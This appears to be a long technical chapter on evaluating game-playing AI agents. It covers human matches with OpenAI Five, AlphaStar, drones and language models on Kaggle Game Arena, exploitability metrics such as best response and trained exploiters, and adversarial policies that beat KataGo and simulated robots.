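The rules also changed before the two losses. Until then, each hero had its own indestructible courier, which kept delivering healing items and let the agent attack almost without pause. OpenAI switched to the standard single courier only six days before *The International 2018* (OpenAI, 2018) reported the results. OpenAI doubts that the switch caused the losses, but the opponents were also stronger and a third party supplied the line-ups, so two games are too few to separate the causes.

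OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0 in a best-of-three match, the first time an AI had beaten the world champions at an esport. The result is weak evidence of how often the agent would beat OG, because an agent with an even chance in each game would win the first two a quarter of the time.

### Four days open to the public

OpenAI opened the agent to everyone the following week, saying it wanted to find out how far people could exploit it or reliably beat it (OpenAI, 2019). Irpan (2019), writing just after the OG match, expected someone to find an unorthodox strategy that the bots handled badly.

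Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them. People often quit when they were losing, and Berner and colleagues counted those games as wins. Excluding the 3,140 abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

That average includes every team that entered, and teams played only 2.3 games on average. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games. Only 29 teams won, but one won ten times. If every team had a 0.6% chance in each game, a run of ten wins would be practically impossible, so the average doesn't predict how the agent will do against a team that has found a weakness.

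ONE Esports describes how that team won ten games in a row. Its players avoided large fights, which were the agent's strength, and attacked along separate routes. They kept the protection on their buildings active by killing the agent's soldiers before they could reach the human base. They also used invisibility, which the agent handled poorly, to attack buildings and escape. The agent was slow to defend its Ancient, so players who had bought items for damaging buildings could destroy it quickly.

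OpenAI's Greg Brockman concluded that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that works on hand-written game bots. This seems fair, since the people who beat the agent had an average rating of about 6,500, and a rating of 5,000 was enough to be in the top 5% of players. But the strategy was repeatable, and players had only four days to find and share others.

Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. We can't tell from this whether the second agent would also have coped with invisible attackers and players who refuse to fight, because OpenAI Five had learned the game in much the same way.

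### AlphaStar's matches and ladder games

In StarCraft II, each player chooses one of three races, gathers resources, and builds an army. *AlphaStar* (2019), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, reports private matches in December 2018 between the program of the same name and two professionals, TLO and MaNa. AlphaStar won both matches 5–0. All ten games used the same map, and both sides played Protoss, a race TLO didn't normally play. AlphaStar also received data on every visible unit across the map, while the humans saw one part at a time and had to move a camera to see the rest.

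Korzekwa (2019) points out in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that a different AlphaStar agent played each game. If MaNa noticed a weakness in one agent, he could not exploit it in a later game against that agent.

In January 2019, MaNa played a live game against a new version that had to use a camera. DeepMind had rated this version above 7,000 based on internal games, higher than either professional. MaNa won by harassing the agent, which exposed its poor control of its units. Korzekwa suspects that the main reasons were the camera and the agent's short training time, which was half that of the agents that beat MaNa. It is also possible that the earlier agents had the same weakness and MaNa had not yet found it.

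Critics also objected to AlphaStar's speed. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, well below MaNa's 390, but the two players used their actions differently. Korzekwa looked at the fastest five-second bursts in each game. In their second game, MaNa's fastest burst came early, when he was switching between his workers and a building without giving new orders, while AlphaStar's came during battle, when every action mattered. Professionals in other games typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat. AlphaStar needed a burst of nearly 500 or more in every win over MaNa.

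DeepMind had argued that AlphaStar won through better decisions. Korzekwa thinks it probably won because of its speed, but found it hard to separate precise combat orders from routine or pointless clicks. The later restrictions suggest DeepMind took the criticism seriously.

The restricted version played on Battle.net, StarCraft II's online matchmaking system, in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave it a camera view and allowed at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Professional players helped to set the conditions. The human opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but didn't know which of their games were against AlphaStar. The final version played 30 games with each race:

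| Race | Rating |
|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 |
| Terran | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 5,835 |

These ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players in Europe. A rating based on 30 games against equally rated opponents has a margin of error of about 250 points. The same method gave TLO a rating of 6,334 from 200 games, which is too close to the Protoss agent's rating, given that margin, to say which player was stronger. If both ratings were exact, the agent would win about 46% of their games. The less restricted version's 5–0 win had suggested a much bigger difference.

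AlphaStar was difficult to keep anonymous. Its identity leaked after 50 games of an earlier test, and the team spread the final test over several accounts. Korzekwa describes how players recognised it from replays. It never used control groups, the shortcuts strong players use to select sets of units, and it sometimes trapped itself in its base with its own buildings. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder test doesn't directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against people who play it repeatedly.

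### Drones racing against people

A physical race tests how well an agent copes with imperfect sensors and how often it crashes, which a simulation can leave out. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) holds races between autonomous drones and human pilots, who steer using video from the drone's camera. In 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology became the first to beat human champions in an international competition, according to ESA (2025). Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot in Abu Dhabi’s $1 million prize* reports that it beat three champion pilots. In the contest between AI teams, it flew two laps of a 170-metre course in 17 seconds, an average of 72 km/h.

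In January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine final after the drone made a mistake (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). A different team built this drone and a different pilot flew against it, so the result doesn't mean that autonomous drones had got worse.

tbreak's *Man vs Machine* reports that TII Racing's drone had also set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds. But lap time doesn't measure how reliably a drone finishes. Suppose a drone beats the human whenever it finishes, but crashes in 40% of heats. Its best lap would make it look unbeatable, yet it would win only 60% of heats and lose more than a quarter of best-of-nine finals. Organisers should report how many runs each drone completed as well as its best time.

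All the autonomous drones in 2026 carried the same minimal sensors, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026). This makes it easier to compare the teams' software, but the results could differ with better sensors. The track matters too. Kim knew the course by heart, and the race was indoors, without wind or rain. A test on an unfamiliar outdoor course might favour either side. Lap times from different courses aren't comparable.

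### Language models in Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena with Google DeepMind in August 2025 to test language models on games. It opened with a chess knockout between eight models, with up to four games per match. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4.

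The knockout was mainly an exhibition. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says the official ranking would come from a separate round robin, with over a hundred games between every pair of models. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that Kaggle later described the round robin as having 40 or more games per pair. With eight models, 40 games per pair makes 1,120 in total, compared with at most 28 in the knockout. When two models score about evenly, 40 games give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

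The round robin gave o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 a rating of 1395. By the Elo formula, o3 should score about 84% against Grok 4. A player who wins 84% of games will win four in a row about half the time, so o3's 4–0 win in the final is consistent with these ratings. However, someone who saw only the final could easily think that Grok 4 had no chance.

The models received the position as text and had no tools or program to check their moves. A specialised chess engine would have beaten all of them, so o3's first place showed only that it was the best of these models under these conditions.

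Game Arena added two games with hidden information in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes Werewolf, in which a team of villagers tries to identify hidden werewolves through conversation. Models play on both sides, so the game tests the ability to deceive and to detect deception. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the leaderboards for both chess and Werewolf at the time.

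Chess uses Elo ratings and Werewolf uses an "Equilibrium Rating", so a 100-point lead in one may not mean the same as in the other. In a team game such as Werewolf, a rating method also has to separate each model's contribution from that of its teammates. The Werewolf results also list the average cost of running each model for a game.

The poker test is two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, with a knockout for the leading models and a separate full leaderboard. Kelly announced it before the results and didn't specify a rating unit. Researchers usually report poker results as winnings. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that its fixed opponent program beat Slumbot, an earlier champion program, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Unlike a win rate, this figure depends on how much the players won as well as how often.

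### Making a competition fairer, and the cost

More games reduce the role of luck, but people's time is limited. At 45 minutes each, a hundred games of Dota 2 would take a professional team 75 hours, and the measured win rate could still be off by 10 percentage points. Games between agents need no human players, so organisers can run a long round robin first and save the human matches for the leading agents.

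Organisers can limit an agent's speed and what it can see, as DeepMind did. They should limit speed in short bursts as well as on average, and limit reaction time too. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that an early version of OpenAI Five reacted in about 80 milliseconds. The version that beat OG took 217 milliseconds, close to the typical human figure of 250. These limits weaken the agent, and somebody has to judge what counts as human speed. They make sense for comparing decision-making, but the unrestricted result is more relevant if the agent will work at full speed in use.

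Organisers can prevent rules that favour the agent by insisting on the standard game or letting outsiders choose the maps and line-ups. Preparing an agent for these conditions may take more training than its developer can provide. Before the OG match, OpenAI tried to expand its agent's pool to 25 heroes, but the agent reached only about the top 5% of players with the new heroes. When restrictions are unavoidable, the headline result should include them.

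People need time to learn how an agent plays, so the organisers can keep one frozen version online for weeks, publish its games and pay people who beat it. But once players share a winning strategy, the agent's win rate no longer measures its strength against people who haven't prepared. It is therefore best to run an anonymous ladder before the open challenge. People can also learn to use attacks that a computer finds, as they did with one that beats Go programs.

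Entrants can also tune their agents between rounds. During the 2017 matches, one professional won a game by buying an unusual item early, and OpenAI added that purchase to the bot's training. Sumail lost 6–0 to a bot updated that day, but won two games out of three against the previous day's version. These updates were a reasonable way to improve the bot, but the week's results come from several versions, so they can't be added together as one agent's record.

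In a ranked competition, the organisers can require a frozen entry, limit the number of resubmissions, and hold the final round against unseen opponents or on unseen maps. Developers then get less feedback and may lose because of a small bug they could easily have fixed. Secrecy also makes the competition harder for outsiders to check. Game Arena publishes the code that connects models to its games, so anyone can look for unfair treatment, but developers can use the same code to train their models for the test.

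## Measuring how far a best response can exploit an agent

Even an open challenge tests an agent only against the people who enter. Exploitability instead measures how much the best possible opponent would gain against the agent, even if no one has ever played that way.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. A game may have several equilibria, but they all give the first player the same average result, called the value of the game.

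Exploitability is a best response's gain beyond this value. Many games favour one seat, so evaluators usually test the agent in both. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use this formula:

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{a - b}{2}, \qquad a = \max_{\sigma} J(\sigma, \pi_2), \qquad b = \min_{\tau} J(\pi_1, \tau)$$

$J$ is the first player's average return, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the agent's policies in the first and second seats, and $\sigma$ and $\tau$ stand for any policies an opponent could use in those seats. So $a$ is the most an opponent can win on average from the first seat, and $b$ is the lowest return an opponent in the second seat can force on the agent. Half the difference is what the opponent wins per game if it plays each seat half the time. The value of the game cancels out, so the evaluator doesn't need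 to know it.

Some papers, including *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), report the difference without halving it and call it NashConv. This doubles the same agent's score, so readers should check the definition before comparing figures.

Suppose a policy for rock, paper, scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts +1 and a loss −1:

| Policy | Against constant rock | Against constant paper | Against constant scissors | Exploitability |
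|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

The half-rock policy averages 0 against both a copy of itself and a player who chooses uniformly at random, so neither match reveals a problem. But constant paper beats it by an average of 0.25 a game, because the half-rock policy loses half of those games and wins only a quarter. The table needs only three opponents because no mixture of moves can do better against a fixed policy than its best single move.

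Nash averaging finds an equilibrium among the agents in a pool, whereas exploitability allows any legal policy as the opponent. The half-rock policy would look unbeatable in a pool where no agent favours paper.

### Computing it exactly

Once the agent is frozen, its choices are like dice rolls with known probabilities, and the opponent faces a single-player problem. A program can solve this by working through the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves and chance events:

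1. For each situation the opponent could face, calculate the probability of every hidden state that fits what the opponent has seen.
2. At the end of each line of play, weight the payoffs by these probabilities.
3. Work backwards. Choose the best action wherever the opponent decides, and average over the possibilities wherever chance or the agent decides.
4. Repeat from the other seat, and average the two results.

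In a simple betting game, both players put in one chip. The agent is equally likely to hold a strong card or a weak one, and the opponent always holds a card ranked between them. The agent can bet another chip, and the opponent must then call or fold. If the agent doesn't bet, the higher card wins. Suppose the agent always bets with the strong card and bluffs with the weak one half the time.

After a bet, the agent's card is strong with probability 2/3. The opponent therefore loses 0.67 chips on average by calling and 1 by folding, so the best response is to call. The agent bets in 75% of hands, and the opponent wins one chip in each of the others, so the opponent averages −0.25 chips per hand.

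In equilibrium, the agent bluffs with only a third of its weak cards and the opponent averages −0.33 chips a hand. The best response therefore gains 0.08 chips a hand from the agent's excessive bluffing. The agent still wins overall, so an agent can be exploitable without losing.

The opponent must make the same choice whichever card the agent holds. If a programming error let the opponent see the card, it would call only the bluffs and average +0.25, and the agent's exploitability in this seat would appear to be seven times its true value.

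This calculation visits every game state, which is impractical in large games. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) estimate in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that it would take ten years for two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, at three billion states a second. They reduced this to 76 days of processor time, or about a day on 72 processors. Most of the speedup came from treating equivalent suits as one and from reusing the agent's probabilities for all the hands an opponent might hold.

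Among programs from a 2010 poker competition, the least exploitable lost 13.5 big blinds per 100 hands to a best response. The competition's top-ranked program lost 30.0, though the two were almost even when they played each other. For comparison, folding every hand loses 75, and a strong professional aims to win about 5.

Johanson and colleagues also found a form of overfitting in these programs, which learned by solving a simplified version of poker. As training continued, their exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell quickly and then began to rise slowly.

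### Exact scores for seven algorithms

Before 2025, researchers mostly reported exact exploitability only for very small games. They often used Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with 936 information states, or situations that a player can tell apart. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games with between 6 and 27 million information states. The games are Liar's Dice, two versions of tic-tac-toe, and two versions of the connection game Hex on a small board. The two versions of each game have different rules, and in all four, players can't see each other's moves.

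Researchers had widely believed that simple policy-gradient methods such as PPO fail in games with hidden information, because self-play can go round in circles. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had just tuned these methods badly. They compared three of them with four more specialised algorithms:

| Approach | Algorithms | Exploitability across the five games |
|---|---|---|
| Simple policy gradients | PPO, PPG, MMD | Lowest overall, with little difference between them |
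| Policy gradients with rewards adjusted to stop cycling | R-NaD | Occasionally as low, usually higher |
| Fictitious play, which responds to an average of past policies | NFSP | Occasionally as low, usually higher |
| Double oracle, which responds to a chosen mixture of past policies | PSRO | Mostly high, though some runs solved one game |
| Counterfactual regret, which tracks how much better other actions would have done | ESCHER | High in every game |

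The study tried 50 random settings for each combination of algorithm and game, with three seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. It then trained the best five settings for each combination again with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. All 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps.

The simple methods again matched or beat the rest when the resulting agents played each other. Head-to-head results can disagree with exploitability, so this agreement makes the finding more convincing.

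One likely reason for the simple methods' poor reputation is that researchers set the entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random, too low. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular training libraries ranged from 0 to 0.01. A baseline agent trained with those defaults would have been too predictable.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret, which have dozens of variants. Other settings or longer training might change how the algorithms rank, and early tests suggested that all of them were still improving at 10 million steps. The researchers ask readers to examine the tuning closely, because they did it themselves and expected the specialised methods to lose.

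Later work supports some of this caution. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) used three of the five games and reported lower exploitability for its baselines than Rudolph and colleagues had. A modified version of PPO reduced it by at least another 15%. Each run covered about 4 million games, which in tic-tac-toe means at least 20 million moves, so longer training may explain part of the improvement over the earlier figures. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) argues that the five games hardly test exploration because their rewards are easy to find. The ranking may not hold in games where an agent can play for a long time without learning whether it is doing well.

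### Local best response

No-limit Texas hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, has around $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many for calculating a best response exactly. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a test called local best response, which requires less computation. It plays ordinary hands against the frozen program but has access to the program's action probabilities for any cards the program might hold.

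At the start of a hand, the tester treats all the program's possible hands as equally likely. Whenever the program acts, the tester multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would act that way with it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To choose its own action, it looks one move ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again. If it doesn't have to match an earlier bet, the expected gain from betting $a$ is

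$$U(a) = f P + (1-f)\left[w(P+a) - (1-w)a\right]$$

where $P$ is the pot, $f$ is the chance that the program folds, and $w$ is the tester's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and the tester considers betting 10. If the program folds 40% of the time and the tester wins 45% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times (9 - 5.5) = 6.1$ chips. The tester compares this with its other options and takes the best.

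Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs, including the second and third best from 2016. Each was exploitable for at least 318 big blinds per 100 hands, more than four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The top three programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands of each other, so the tournament results did not reveal weaknesses this large.

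The tester's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. The tester follows the rules of poker, so it can't win more on average than a true best response, but it may win much less. A loss by the tester therefore doesn't show that a program is safe. One program in the study had learned with full information about the cards but only a few bet sizes. The tester lost 53.6 big blinds per 100 hands against it when restricted to those sizes, although a true best response with the same restriction would have won 9. When the tester could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 240.

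More options don't always help a short-sighted search. Against one of the other programs, the tester won 57 big blinds per 100 hands when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the start. It won 468 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, because its early bets had been making the program fold.

### Training an approximate best response

Local best response relies on knowledge of poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses the more general method of training a new agent against the frozen one. This exploiter combines reinforcement learning with search. It can use the frozen agent's probabilities to infer hidden information, but it never sees the hidden cards.

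In Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, where the exact answer is available for comparison, exploiters with neural networks found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. In a larger poker game, the best method depended on the opponent:

| Opponent | Share found by the trained exploiter | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Plays at random | 99% | 65% |

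Local best response did well against the player who always calls because it assumes that nobody will bet again, and that player never bets. An evaluator who has the resources to run both methods should do so and keep the higher result.

An exploiter's failure to beat an agent is weak evidence that the agent has no weaknesses. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an agent saved after 50,000 training updates but not the versions saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. But even with search, the final agent couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, so it was far from perfect.

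Training an exploiter is also expensive. In Leduc hold'em, the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds and the trained version 150 seconds. The chess and Go experiments used 68 specialised processors for a day. It therefore makes sense to train an exploiter only when exact computation is out of reach, and to follow a procedure like this:

1. Try the search on a few agents whose exploitability is known, to check that it can find weaknesses.
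2. Freeze the agent and train several exploiters in each seat, preferably with different algorithms. *NashPG* (2025) starts a new exploiter for every checkpoint, so that none benefits from earlier practice.
3. Continue until further training stops helping. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) used three exploiters and checked that the last 50 rounds of training had changed each result by less than 1%.
4. Choose the best exploiter, then measure its winnings in new games.
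5. Report the result as a lower bound, along with the training budget.

Suppose the best exploiter averages +0.20 over 1,000 new games worth +1 or −1 each, split equally between the seats. The margin of error is about 0.06, so the agent's exploitability is probably at least 0.14. If the exploiter had averaged −0.20, the evaluator would have learned almost nothing, because exploitability is never below zero.

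### Exploiters against a Liar's Poker agent

*Beyond Reasoning* tracked the progress of Solly, its Liar's Poker agent, by training exploiters against it. In the three-player version, each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3 and bids on how often a digit appears across all the hands. One exploiter for each seat trained for a million steps against two copies of a Solly checkpoint.

The exploiters won about 1 unit per round against a very early checkpoint of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. A player who won every round with a bid could average at most 2. Solly had become harder for these exploiters to beat, but they all had the same training budget, so the later checkpoints may also have weaknesses that take longer to find. Larger networks did no better, which makes it less likely that the exploiters were too small.

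In the two-player version, a trained exploiter beat Solly by 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. Elite human players beat Solly by 4 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 10. The human result comes from only 100 hands, so it can't show whether people exploited Solly less than the exploiter did.

### Opponents who don't play a best response

Real opponents seldom play a best response, because they would need to know what the agent does in every situation. Johanson and colleagues doubt that anyone without this knowledge could win the full 13.5 big blinds per 100 hands from the least exploitable program in their study. PULPO, one of the more exploitable programs, won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings, because it was better at taking money from weak players.

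Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, note that a less exploitable policy can do worse than a more exploitable one against a variety of opponents. They propose testing policies against opponents that respond less than perfectly. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes an agent for repeated rock, paper, scissors that lost very little to any opponent in its pool but won almost nothing, and had a worse combined score than a bot that played at random.

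To measure how well an agent punishes mistakes, *AlphaExploitem* (2026) divides the agent's winnings against an opponent by what a best response would win. Against the half-rock policy, a best response wins 0.25 a game and a uniform player wins 0% of that. A player who chooses paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each wins 0.10, or 40% of what is available. But this player would lose 0.40 a game to constant scissors, so exploiting others trades off against being safe from them.

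Exploitability also distinguishes poorly between agents in games that end only in a win or a loss. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess agent with one losing line gets the same worst possible score as an agent that always resigns. They suggest also reporting how much training an exploiter needs, which depends on the exploiter's algorithm but would easily distinguish these two agents.

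Whether the objection matters depends on how the agent will be used. If it plays each stranger once, its results against ordinary opponents are more informative than its exploitability. If people can download it or play it thousands of times, they can search for a weakness and share what they find, as happened with the Go program KataGo. Exploitability is then much closer to the risk the agent faces.

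### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent with zero exploitability can't lose on average if it plays both seats equally often. This guarantee doesn't extend to games with more players. Fan and Farina define exploitability for any number of players as the average amount that each could gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. A score of zero still means the players are in a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't protect one player when several others change their policies together.

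Three players each choose heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays 1 unit to each of them. When everyone always plays heads, nobody can gain by switching alone, so exploitability is zero. But if two players both switch to tails, the one still playing heads loses 2 units every round. Choosing at random reduces that player's average loss to 1 unit if the other two keep matching each other, and no policy can do better in the worst case.

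A group of agents can get a low exploitability score without playing well. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), which studies a seven-player strategy game, warns that agents could all follow a fixed script and unite against anyone who departs from it. An exploiter would do badly against them, but each of them might also do badly in a game with six unfamiliar agents.

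The measure is still useful for finding out whether one player can exploit several copies of the agent. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) tested this both with a trained exploiter and with expert players who repeatedly faced six copies of the agent. The exploiters in the Liar's Poker study's three-player games also played alone against copies of the agent.

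Solly's human matches used the reverse arrangement, with two experts against one copy of the agent. Solly won 0.17 units per hand over 100 hands, with a standard error of 0.15, so the result is consistent with no difference in skill. An evaluator could run a harder test by training two exploiters together against one copy. In the heads-or-tails game, the pair could learn to match each other and leave the agent as the odd one out, which a lone exploiter cannot do.

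## Training an opponent to defeat a fixed agent

An adversary is an opponent trained to defeat one frozen agent, called the victim. The exploiters in the previous section were adversaries used mainly to put a lower bound on exploitability. Adversaries are also useful because their games show how a strong agent fails. The best-known victim is KataGo, a free program and one of the superhuman Go programs mentioned in the introduction.

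### Setting up the attack

The procedure for training exploiters in the previous section also works here, with the adversary rewarded only for beating this victim. The evaluator should freeze the victim's search settings and the rules of the game as well as its network, and add four steps:

1. State the attacker's access. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the victim's actions. With gray-box access, the attacker can also run the victim's network on any position but can't read its parameters.
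2. Set a computing budget for training the adversary, and another for each move it makes.
3. Test the best adversary with the victim at several search settings.
4. Play the adversary against ordinary opponents to find out whether it is a good player or is only good against this victim.

The result means little unless it is reported with the attacker's access to the victim and training budget. An attacker who can read the victim's parameters can copy it and win half the games without any training. With an unlimited budget, an attacker can train a stronger program of the same kind, but its wins would reveal nothing about the victim's particular weaknesses.

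### Robots that win by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this test on games between two simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. Each adversary had black-box access to its victim and trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

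The adversary stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact.

Perhaps any strange opponent would have confused the runner. To check, Gleave and colleagues tried blockers that moved at random or not at all, and these won less than 1% of games. The team then hid the blocker's position from the runner by feeding it a fixed, typical position instead:

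| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Seeing a normal blocker helps the runner, but seeing the adversary makes it lose. The adversary therefore wins by affecting what the runner observes, not by physically blocking it. It does this only by moving its own body, unlike attacks that alter the victim's sensor readings directly.

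The comparison with random and motionless opponents matters because some victims lose even to those. In a penalty shoot-out, such opponents sometimes won 30% to 50% of games, so a 50% win rate for an adversary there would be very little evidence that it had learned to exploit the victim.

The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary with fewer joints has fewer ways to confuse its victim, but four-legged robots are also harder to topple, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

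The robots were also far from expert players, which left open whether much stronger agents would have the same kind of weakness.

### Adapting the attack to Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, a Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. KataGo searches ahead using a neural network that proposes moves and evaluates positions. The number of positions it searches before each move is called its number of visits, and more visits normally make it stronger.

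The adversary had gray-box access to KataGo and began with random parameters. It also used search. A program that learns by self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves during search, whereas the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

This version of the search does not model KataGo's own search. A more accurate version simulates KataGo's whole search at every step, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Against KataGo with 8 visits, one adversary won 88% of games with the more accurate version and 15% with the simpler one.

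An untrained adversary that always loses to a superhuman program learns little from its games, as with the chess exploiter in the previous section. Wang and colleagues therefore started by training their adversary against early KataGo checkpoints that didn't search. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they made KataGo stronger, first by using later checkpoints and then by giving it more search visits per move.

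### The objection about scoring rules

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's. (A GPU-day here is one day's work by a V100, a graphics processor made for data centres.)

The adversary held a small corner and scattered stones across territory that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were doomed and remove them before counting, and KataGo would have won. But the match used Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go, which count every stone still on the board. KataGo therefore got no points for the large territory where the adversary had scattered its stones.

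The objection is that this trick exploits a scoring convention and shows little about how well KataGo plays Go. KataGo had trained with these rules and was set to use them, so passing was a real mistake. Still, a user who scores games the way humans do would have little reason to worry about it.

Wang and colleagues addressed the objection by blocking the trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version won 46% of games against the original.

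They then repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This is known as the cyclic attack. It doesn't depend on how the players count hopeless stones, because KataGo's stones are removed from the board.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins against patched KataGo | Adversary's wins against original KataGo |
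|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,048 games | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | – | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | – | 72% of 50 games |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The last two figures have margins of error of 11 to 12 points, so the drop between them could be due to chance. Even so, more search clearly helped KataGo, though it did not make it safe.

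### A specialist that amateurs can beat

The adversary beats a superhuman program but loses to amateurs, so it isn't a better Go player than the program. Wang and colleagues also put it on a public Go server for a month, where novices beat it too.

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, then suddenly switched to predicting a loss, often one move before the capture. The adversary gained nothing from searching more than 600 positions per move, whereas a good general player would normally benefit from looking further ahead.

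Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player weaker than an amateur should win almost none. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo.

People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The researcher even won when the bot started with nine extra stones, a lead that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

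A match in July 2026 shows how large that effect is. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo only 2–1 even with a two-stone head start. Shin won the deciding game mainly by avoiding fights and securing territory. Someone using the cyclic attack won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. The comparison is inexact because KataGo's version and time limits differed between the two cases.

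Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their targeted search found them.

### Why an old attack can't test a new defence

A natural defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, and the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the runner was retrained. The defence had some effect, because the new adversary won by tripping the runner instead of confusing it. But a test with only the old adversary would have greatly overstated that effect.

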